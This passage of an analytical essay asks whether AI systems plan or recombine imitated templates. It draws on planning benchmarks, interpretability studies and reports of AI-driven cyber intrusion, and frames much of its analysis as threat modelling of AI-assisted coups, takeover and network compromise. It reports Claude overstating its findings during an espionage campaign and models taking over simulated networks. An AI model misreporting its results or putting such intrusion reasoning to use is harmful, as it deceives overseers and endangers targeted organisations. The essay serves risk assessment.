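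Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, found a similar problem with programs that copy whatever people did when they earned a requested score. Suppose reaching the study earns ten points and reaching the hall earns one. A program that starts in the kitchen and is asked for ten points has no example to follow, because nobody who started there earned ten. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that such methods can't, in general, stitch examples together, even with infinite data.

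One remedy is to edit the examples. A researcher can take a walk that ends in the hall, find another that goes from there to the study, and relabel the first as a walk towards the study, so that the program can copy it. Ghugare and colleagues propose adding similar examples, but this assumes that both groups of walkers were in the same situation in the hall. If the study was locked and the second group already had a key, a program that starts in the kitchen will get stuck at the study door. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead proposes that the program estimate how likely each action is to lead to the goal and prefer the most likely one, which brings back a form of consequence prediction.

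Larger models may be better at stitching together parts of different examples than the theory suggests. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) compares a learning method that should be good at stitching with one that shouldn't, and finds that network size makes more difference than the choice of method. However, both methods learn to estimate how well actions will turn out, so the comparison doesn't test pure copying.

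*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) considers a two-armed robot folding laundry, where the best way to fold may not appear in any single recording. One network proposes actions to get from a moment in one recording to a moment in another. A second network predicts whether those actions would get there and how many steps they would take, and the method keeps only the connections that pass this check. It therefore doesn't need an accurate model of the whole task. This is a working example of the local-prediction reading, because the recordings supply most of the plan and the method uses prediction only to connect the pieces.

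Plans for taking power may have the same kind of gap as the three rooms. One history might describe how a group of officers seized a capital, and another how a popular government survived its first year. A system could put the second after the first, but the officers would then need public support that only the popular government had. Reading more histories of either kind might not reveal the problem.

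### Mistakes over a long task

Even if the pieces of a plan fit together, the plan may be too long for an imitator to finish. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) how small copying errors can grow. An imitator learns from the situations its teacher encountered, so a mistake may put it in a situation the teacher never faced, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

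Suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step, and never recovers from its first one. On average, it spends about 0.05 steps of a ten-step task off course, but about 4.9 steps of a hundred-step task. The task is ten times as long and the damage is about ninety times as great. If the imitator recovered after every mistake, the damage would only be ten times as great. In general, if ε is the chance of a mistake in the situations that the teacher meets and T is the number of steps, the extra cost of copying is at most

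$$\varepsilon T^2$$

when a bad step costs at most one unit. One solution is to let the imitator act, and then ask the teacher what it should have done in the situations it got itself into. This is possible for a driving program with an instructor, but no experienced plotter is available to correct a model's attempts at a coup. The written record gives some help, because it includes some mistakes and recoveries, such as those in *The Perfect Heist*.

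People often cite the squared term as a reason why copying must fail at long tasks. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra corrected this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied learners that use the same rule at every step and train in the way that developers pretrain language models, by raising the probability of what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator doesn't act at random, the learner's shortfall is at most roughly

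$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and R is the largest total reward possible in one attempt. The length of the task appears only through R. A parcel either arrives or it doesn't, so R is one whether the delivery takes ten steps or a thousand. If every step earns its own reward, doubling the length doubles the shortfall instead of quadrupling it. This is possible partly because a longer demonstration also gives the learner more examples of the same rule.

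So a task's length alone doesn't make imitation fail. But the guarantee assumes that the learner works in the same environment as the demonstrator and could represent the demonstrator's policy. It is also weaker when n, the number of demonstrations of the task itself, is smaller. A model has plenty of demonstrations of writing an email and none of taking control from all humanity. If it assembles a long plan from shorter ones, it has no guarantee that they will work together.

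### Copying a method

The templates discussed so far have been sequences of actions, but a model can also learn a general method and apply it to a case that nobody wrote about. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Laura Ruis and colleagues, looks for this using influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. The study covered two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million training documents. The researchers asked 40 factual questions and 40 that needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line.

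The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, and each question depended on a different set. For reasoning questions, they almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. They tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or some code, and the same documents influenced questions of the same kind with different numbers.

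A model that has learned a method needs fewer templates, which strengthens the case for copying. One method for finding slopes works for every line because slopes always work the same way, but people respond differently to the same approach. A method of persuasion that worked on one general may offend another, and a model would need to know something about both to predict whether it will work again. The evidence is also limited because influence functions are approximate and the problems were easy. It can't show whether the model predicts consequences when it uses a method. That requires a test of the model's behaviour, such as an obfuscation test.

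### Whether training by reward adds abilities

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether training by reward gives a pretrained model new abilities or only helps it choose among things it could already do. If it only helps the model choose, even the leading systems may be recombining what people wrote, whereas the limits of copying apply less to them if it adds abilities.

Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after training by reward. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the reward-trained models were often better only when k was small, and the original models often did better with many attempts.

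Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of its attempts. It will solve about five of them if it gets one attempt at each, and about 99 if it gets a hundred. After training by reward, it solves 80 of the problems every time but never solves the other 20. It now solves 80 problems with one attempt at each, up from about five, but still only 80 with a hundred attempts, down from about 99. In this example, training made the model more reliable but didn't enable it to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

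The original model can also reach some correct final answers by luck, which helps it more when it has many attempts. Reliability still matters when judging danger, because a plotter may get only one attempt, whereas a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem are useful if somebody can check the answers. A model that goes from one success in twenty to four in five is much more dangerous, whether or not we call that a new ability.

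*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, whose names gave no hint of what they did, and then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two operations. The model learned to solve problems that combined more than two, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's separate steps. Training the model to imitate written solutions to the same problems produced neither result. This counts against imitation in particular, because the model was shown good examples of combining operations and still didn't learn to combine them.

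*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two positions on whether training with rewards can teach a model new skills. Sceptics argue that a model can only be rewarded for solutions it sometimes produces by itself, so training can't teach it solutions it never produces. Other researchers designed artificial tasks to separate simple skills from combined ones, and found large improvements in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The paper agrees with the second group, and argues that a model builds up long chains of reasoning by getting better at smaller tasks it can already solve.

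The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose a problem needs eight steps, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 15,000 attempts, so in practice it can't solve it. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 43% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the full solution is new in any sense that matters to a user.

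Later work has examined how much a pretrained model can already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which pretrained models already checked their work and went back to correct mistakes, and one that found further training mainly taught them when to do so. Another study recovered much of the gain from further training in one model, without any training, just by starting its answer with "Alright". *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares these explanations on hard competition problems, and its subtitle describes the gain as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

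A few decisions can be enough to change the outcome of a long task, as they were for SearchBot. But nobody rewards a model for completed takeovers, so any skill it has at combining the steps of a takeover would have to carry over from other work. Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of this skill carries over when a model already knows the separate steps, though the steps in that experiment were tidy operations that did the same thing every time.

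## Testing whether a language model recalls a plan or works it out

A recalled plan and a newly worked-out one can be word for word the same, so a judge can't tell from the plan alone where the model got it. The difference shows when the problem changes. A judge can start with problems the model probably knows, then rename everything in them, then change what one action does, and then force the model off its usual route. After that, it also helps to read the model's reasoning and, where researchers have access, examine its internal activity. A model can pass or fail at each stage for reasons unrelated to foresight, so the judge should consider the results together.

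### Start with familiar problems

The standard familiar problem is Blocksworld, in which the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. Researchers write such problems in the format of facts, preconditions and effects that Nebel and Koehler used, so a program can check every step of an answer without human judgment.

If a model fails to solve Blocksworld problems, further tests are unnecessary because there is no success to explain. A pass doesn't show whether the model recalled the plans or worked them out, since Blocksworld has been in AI textbooks for decades and the model may have read thousands of solutions.

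For a long time, models mostly failed. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) write that language models of that time couldn't reliably solve even simple planning tasks, and that some solved none once the names were disguised.

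In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains (families of problems with the same kinds of action). The best two models solved 63.4%. Models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, but badly at tending a bar and tidying a house. Even models without special training in reasoning did well with the lift, so Goebel and Zips suspected that lift problems were in the training text. They couldn't tell whether the successes came from reasoning or recall, because they had not altered the problems.

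PlanBench is now too easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including two disguised sets. Progress is uneven, though. On the same sets, GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside the planning system the paper proposes.

### Rename everything

An obfuscation test renames the actions and facts in a planning problem but keeps every precondition and effect the same. For example, "drive to the office" might become "zq4 to m81", and "door unlocked" might become "k27". A classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions, solves the renamed problem exactly as before because it doesn't use the names' meanings. A language model that depends on familiar wording should do much worse.

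Corrêa and colleagues ran the most demanding version of this test, first posting their results in November 2025 and later adding Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and solutions of over a thousand steps. Each model got the rules, the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had one attempt with no tools. The classical planners had half an hour per problem.

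Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. For example, it could tell that a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid was Sokoban. It did this consistently in four domains (Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, in which robots paint tiles) and never in the other four. The last two columns of the table give the results for each group.

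| | All problems, as written | All problems, renamed | Four domains Gemini recognised | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 104, then 97 | 141, then 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 105, then 91 | 128, then 112 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 73, then 43 | 132, then 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 50, then 12 | 107, then 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5, then 0 | 15, then 0 |
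| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 105 | 129 |

GPT-4.1 solved a few problems before the renaming and none after it, as one would expect of a system that relies on wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems out of 245 and nearly matched the best classical planner even with meaningless names.

This could be because Gemini recognised the disguised domains and recalled what to do. If so, it should have lost fewer problems in the domains it recognised, but its net loss there was seven, the same as its total in the four domains it never recognised (4, 1, 1 and 1). These differences are too small to read much into, since each problem got a single attempt. In Transport, Gemini solved four more problems with the names disguised than without.

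The weaker models show a different pattern. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% of its successes and GPT-5 lost 41%. In the other domains, they lost 24% and 17%. Perhaps those four domains are the best known, so familiar names had helped more there. Those domains may also be harder to keep track of when a grid square is called "k27".

A pass on this test rules out recall by wording, but a model might still be recalling a method. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This well-known method works on any Blocksworld problem and doesn't require looking ahead. The models were also strongest in domains where a plan repeats the same few actions. Gemini may also have recognised more domains than it mentioned, because researchers can only count the ones a model writes that it recognises.

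Failing the renamed problems also doesn't necessarily mean that a model normally recalls its plans. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning for these problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words), so it may have failed some of them only because it ran out of space. People would also find it harder to plan a delivery if the words describing it were replaced with random letters, but that wouldn't show that they normally plan deliveries from memory.

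Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much on GPT-4.1 because of its training on problems that require reasoning. Their results are good evidence that current models can plan in formal domains. Given this explanation, though, they provide little evidence about how far imitation alone would get.

### Change what one action does

The next step is to change one action's effect in an otherwise familiar problem so that the usual method fails. Corrêa and colleagues changed names but not rules, so their results don't cover this case.

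Suppose three blocks are stacked with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom, and the goal is to have B on A. The usual recipe is to put A on the table, put B on the table, then pick up B and place it on A. Now add a rule that a block sticks to the table once it has been placed there. The recipe fails because B is stuck, so the planner has to put A on the table and move B straight onto it.

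A model that recites the recipe will put B on the table, while one that works out the consequences of each action will avoid that move because B could never leave the table again. The judge should also give the model the original problem, because the model may already use the shorter solution there, and that solution works under both rules. The test gives evidence that the model accounted for the new effect only when it used the longer recipe on the original problem and abandoned it on the changed one.

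If a model adjusts its plan correctly when a surface is made sticky, that is only weak evidence that it worked the plan out. Its training text covers glue and wet paint, so it may have already learned not to put things down on sticky surfaces. Success with many unrelated changes, including some unlike anything in ordinary life, would be stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to have learned a template for each.

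Failure is also ambiguous. A model may overlook the altered line because the rest of the problem looks familiar. If it succeeds once someone points out the new rule, it could predict the consequence but didn't do so unprompted. That would still be a serious weakness in a system that had to notice changes for itself. The altered problem may also be harder for any planner, so the judge needs to know how well a classical planner does on both versions.

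### Force a detour

A judge can also push a model off course partway through a plan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi routes. They trained small models, built like language models, on directions between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as north, north-west and east, but no map.

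One model was trained only on 2.9 million shortest taxi routes. Given a start and destination that weren't paired in its training data, it produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, with a fixed chance of this at each turn, and the model had to continue from wherever that left the taxi. They made sure the destination was always still within reach.

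| Chance of interference at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, model trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, model trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of interference at each turn, roughly a third of trips would have interference at least once. Roughly the same share of trips failed, so it seems that one wrong turn was often enough to ruin a route.

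The model trained on wandering trips did far better. It was larger and had 91 million examples, but that isn't the main reason, because an equally large model trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes did as badly as the first. Wandering trips show what to do from all sorts of places, including ones no sensible driver would pass through. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly.

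This is the closest available test of using a copied plan in a changed situation. The model has learned many successful routes and can easily produce more, but it then has to reach the same destination from an unplanned position after something happens that none of those routes allowed for. Published plans also resemble shortest routes more than wandering, since people mostly write down what worked. The test is easier than real life because the streets don't change, but harder because these models could not write out their reasoning or ask for directions, both of which a current language model can do.

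Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models had no coherent map. When they reconstructed a street plan from the routes of the model trained on random walks, it contained streets that would have to pass over other streets. But impossible routes don't prove that a model lacks a map, because a driver with a perfect map who has lost track of the car's position will also give impossible directions.

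Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering model's internal activity and found that this was closer to the truth. They could tell from that activity which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that was correct for that intersection, so it was using the information. Its errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long trip with the destination still far away. When they kept reinforcing the correct position, success in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

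Failing a detour test doesn't prove that a model lacks a world model. For the shortest-route model, however, Beckmann and colleagues' results support the original conclusion that it lacks one. They could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its internal activity, and it succeeded on none of the hardest detours. The model did represent the direction of the destination, but it seems to have combined this with a few memorised routes rather than knowledge of which streets led there.

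Passing the detour test doesn't prove that a model plans ahead either. The wandering model favours legal turns that point towards the destination, and choosing them requires looking only one turn ahead. That usually works in a city laid out as a grid. A test of planning ahead should use detours where heading towards the destination leads into a dead end.

### Read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes a change of plan because putting B down would leave the model stuck, the model has apparently predicted a consequence. It has apparently recalled a plan if the reasoning identifies the problem as Blocksworld and then gives the usual method.

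"Apparently" is necessary because the written reasoning may not have produced the answer. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. The model must already have been likely to give that answer before it wrote the explanation. Likewise, a model could recall a plan and add a written prediction that played no part in producing it, or it could base a plan on a prediction it never wrote down.

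A judge can learn more by changing the model's reasoning than by reading it. The judge could replace "B would be stuck" with "B could be picked up again", let the model continue, and see whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the original sentence probably didn't affect the plan.

### Look at the internal activity

The best-known internal evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line compared the person's hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers found that features (patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned its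 rhyme instead of improvising, which would mean writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 25 poems, inserting the features for another word at that point made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But it also reports that the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

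Intervening on a model's internal state is important because its later outputs can be predictable from its present state even when it isn't planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They therefore set two conditions for planning. Something inside the model must cause the later word, and that same thing must also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

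In one simple test, a model has to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". In the Qwen-3 family of models, the smallest always wrote "a", and only the one with 14 billion weights reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Suppressing that model's features for the planned word made it do worse, so it was planning, but only one word ahead.

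Researchers disagree about how common longer plans are, and part of the disagreement is about what to measure:

- Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, improvised its answer to the carrot couplet. On 60 programming tasks that it could solve, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and their method gave no clear answer for the other 36.
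- Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 open models they tested, from one billion weights upwards. They changed the internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line, and the rhyme changed. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to finish what was left. It supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it.
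- Hanna and Ameisen could also change the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models. But the words that came before a new rhyme prepared for it no better than the old words did. The models seemed to carry the required sound forward and choose a word for it near the end of the line.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break only in larger models. This fits Jacopin's experiments on four small models. Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, which changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These results are also consistent with those of Maar and colleagues, who changed the rhyme in every model by intervening on the last word of the first line, but got a pronounced effect at the line break in only two. Small and large models may keep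 the rhyme in different places.

All of these planning horizons are short. Nainani and colleagues put the distance between the line break and "rabbit" at six tokens. In one of their programming tasks, Gemma wrote a comma because of a "1" that the program would need eight tokens later. When they suppressed the "1", Gemma closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they analysed this way.

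Models can plan further ahead than the six or eight tokens seen in these experiments, which measure only what a model plans without writing out its reasoning. A model that does write out its reasoning can store a long plan in its text, and some of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. Most of the models whose internals researchers can examine are also far smaller than the leading ones. Choosing a rhyme before writing towards it is a modest example of predicting consequences, since the only consequences are in the model's own sentence.

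Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why imitation might produce so little planning. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" during pretraining and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. The model never has to continue from its own mistake, as it would if it were trained by reward on text it had written itself. Imitation does produce some planning, though, since Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma already planned before it was trained to follow instructions. At that stage, it solved only seven of the 13 programming tasks that the finished model solved by planning.

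### Opponents, hidden facts and unstated rules

Passing all of these tests would show only that a model can plan in an unusually simple world. In the problems that Corrêa and colleagues used, nothing changes unless the planner changes it. A tester could add an opponent who tries to make the plan fail, but the score would then depend on the opponent's skill, and no program could certify a plan as correct in advance.

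These problems also can't test how a model handles missing information, because the format includes every relevant fact. If the file left out whether the courier's office door was locked, a good planner would call to ask before leaving the depot. A planner that had only seen complete descriptions might take the omission to mean that the door was open.

Renamed problems also don't test whether a model knows rules that nobody has stated. A courier delivering ice cream knows without being told that it will melt in a warm van. Language models may have an advantage over classical planners here, because their training text contains many facts of this kind. A renamed problem can't measure that advantage, because a planner can't infer that something will melt if it is called only "k27".

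## When trial and correction can replace prediction

A courier who doesn't know whether an office door is locked can drive there and try the handle. If it is locked, the courier goes back to the depot for the key, which wastes a trip but requires no prediction. A system can adapt a template in the same way, by following it until something fails, changing something and trying again. The system makes these attempts during the task itself and has to find out on its own whether they worked, unlike in training by reward.

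A failed attempt shows that something is wrong, but not always what to change. A cook who tasted CHEF's soggy broccoli without knowing the cause would have had to change things at random until the dish improved.

Random changes are practical only if a baker can tell which part of the recipe is wrong. Suppose there are ten possible amounts of water, ten rising times and ten baking times, and only one of each is right. If the baker can judge only the finished loaf, finding the right combination could take 1,000 loaves. It takes at most 30 tries if the baker can check the amount of water by the mixed dough, the rising time by the risen dough, and the baking time by the crust.

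### What a failure costs

Trial and correction works best under four conditions. The system has to survive its failures, and it has to find out quickly whether an attempt worked. It also needs many similar targets, so that when it fails against one, it can use what it learned on the next. Finally, failed attempts must not alert the target's defenders.

A short calculation shows how much survival matters. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that a failed attempt ends the whole effort. Each attempt either succeeds, ends the effort, or leaves the system where it started. If S is the chance of succeeding eventually, then

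$$S = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,S$$

and solving for S gives

$$S=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

An attempt that works only one time in twenty can still be part of a good strategy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05 and each failure is ruinous with probability d = 0.01, the probability S of eventual success is about 0.84. Raising d to 0.5 lowers S to about 0.10. When p and d are both small, S is roughly p/(p + d), so it depends on how likely success is relative to ruin.

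The same formula shows what foresight is worth. Suppose a system that predicts consequences can raise p from 0.05 to 0.5.

| | A failure ends the effort 1% of the time | A failure ends the effort 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, p = 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| One stage, p = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Ten stages in a row, p = 0.05 | 0.18 | About 1 in 16 billion |
| Ten stages in a row, p = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

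Foresight adds little to a single stage where failure has minor consequences, because the system would probably have succeeded without it. It matters much more where failure has serious consequences. It also matters more in a long plan, since even an 84% success rate per stage becomes a problem over ten stages.

These figures assume that p and d stay the same across attempts, that attempts and stages are independent, and that the system has unlimited time and can recognise success. A system that learned from its failures would do better, because p would rise. Other departures from these assumptions make the results worse.

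Time is one of them. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the effort lasts about 17 attempts on average. That is less than a day if each attempt takes an hour, but more than four years if each takes three months.

A target may also be impossible. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on half of all targets and never on the other half. The average is still 0.05, but a system that has to keep trying the same target now succeeds with probability 0.46 instead of 0.84. If it can pick a new target at random for every attempt, the probability returns to 0.84.

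An alert defender reduces the probability of eventual success even more. If each failure halves the chance that the next attempt will work, the probability of eventual success falls from 0.84 to about 0.10, even though d is still only 0.01.

### Why old intrusion methods keep working

Computer intrusion meets the conditions much better than a heist or a coup. Thousands of organisations run the same software, so a method that works on one will often work on others. Computers respond in seconds, and an intruder who fails can usually try somewhere else. Published accounts of intrusions don't describe the next victim's network, but an intruder can learn some of the missing details by trial and error.

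Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), it is the first edition in the report's 19-year history in which stolen login details were not the most common way for attackers to get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. Passwork, which sells password software, reports that they began another 13% with stolen login details and used such details at some point in 39% of breaches.

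So at least 44% of breaches began in one of these two ways. Logging in with a stolen password is a very old method. The 31% is harder to interpret because it includes both previously unreported flaws and flaws that had been public for years.

But many old flaws remain unfixed. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the organisations Verizon surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of them. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers think the growth in exploited flaws has more to do with slow repairs than with help from AI.

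Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams offer an economic explanation for reuse in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022). Developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a flaw, costs a lot, but using it on one more victim costs very little. Their model therefore predicts that attackers who target large numbers of victims will be slow to start using new flaws, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and usually need only one flaw per version of a program. They found this pattern in a large set of recorded attacks.

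Their explanation applies to attackers who don't care whom they hit. Someone who has to get into one particular ministry can't choose the easiest victim. And if AI makes new exploits easy to develop, attackers will have less reason to stick to old ones.

### A campaign with ordinary tools

AI agents can already do much of the work of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

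The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. Its own software mostly connected those tools to Claude and kept track of progress. Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly gain their abilities by coordinating ordinary resources rather than by technical innovation. This is good evidence that recombination can accomplish a lot in computer intrusion. But Claude also looked for weaknesses in each target and wrote code to suit what it found, so it wasn't just repeating earlier attacks.

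People chose the targets and decided whether to go from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the judgement was Claude's. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes before approving the attack. Though short, that review may have been important because it was when someone could weigh the possible gain against the risk of discovery.

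Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have login details that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Quick feedback can correct some of these mistakes, because trying a password shows at once whether it works. But if a system wrongly reported that a general would support a coup, the plotters might not find out until the coup had started.

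Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and it based its estimate of Claude's share partly on the speed and number of requests. "A handful" is also vague, but a few successes among 30 targets can be enough for a spy who wants secrets from any of them. If each intrusion had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker with 30 targets would get into at least one of them 79% of the time, while an attacker who needed one particular target would succeed only 5% of the time.

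### A network where failure costs nothing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far agents get without human help. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack. It did so in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of its ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

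The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, and the two best models finished six and seven in ten.

None of these models faced active defenders. AISI gave them access to the network at the start, built in a route to the end, and imposed no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so d was close to zero. If d is exactly zero, any p above zero eventually leads to success. The models stopped mainly because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens.

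The Last Ones therefore tests agents under conditions where trial and correction should work best. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, which would fit progress made partly by trying again, but longer reasoning could produce the same pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes a similar ambiguity about models that get stuck, since they may lack the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

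Even a moderately watchful defender could greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success. Suppose an intruder needs to complete 32 steps and succeeds on half of all attempts at each one. If failures have no consequences, the intruder always finishes eventually. If each failure has a 1% chance of getting the intruder permanently removed, the chance of finishing is 73%. If the chance of removal is 10%, the chance of finishing falls to 5%.

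AISI has since built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

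This network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said that the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. So the lack of a security team in the test is a good reason for caution about applying the results to well-defended organisations, but a weaker reason for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks either.

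### New flaws and new strategies

A model that finds an unknown flaw of a familiar kind has learned something new about one program, but it hasn't invented a new way of attacking programs. It may not have needed foresight either, since software testers have long found flaws by feeding programs random input and watching for crashes.

A new strategy changes how someone goes about a task. An example would be the first person to compare two editions of a novel by machine instead of reading either. A defender who has prepared for the usual approach may therefore be looking in the wrong place.

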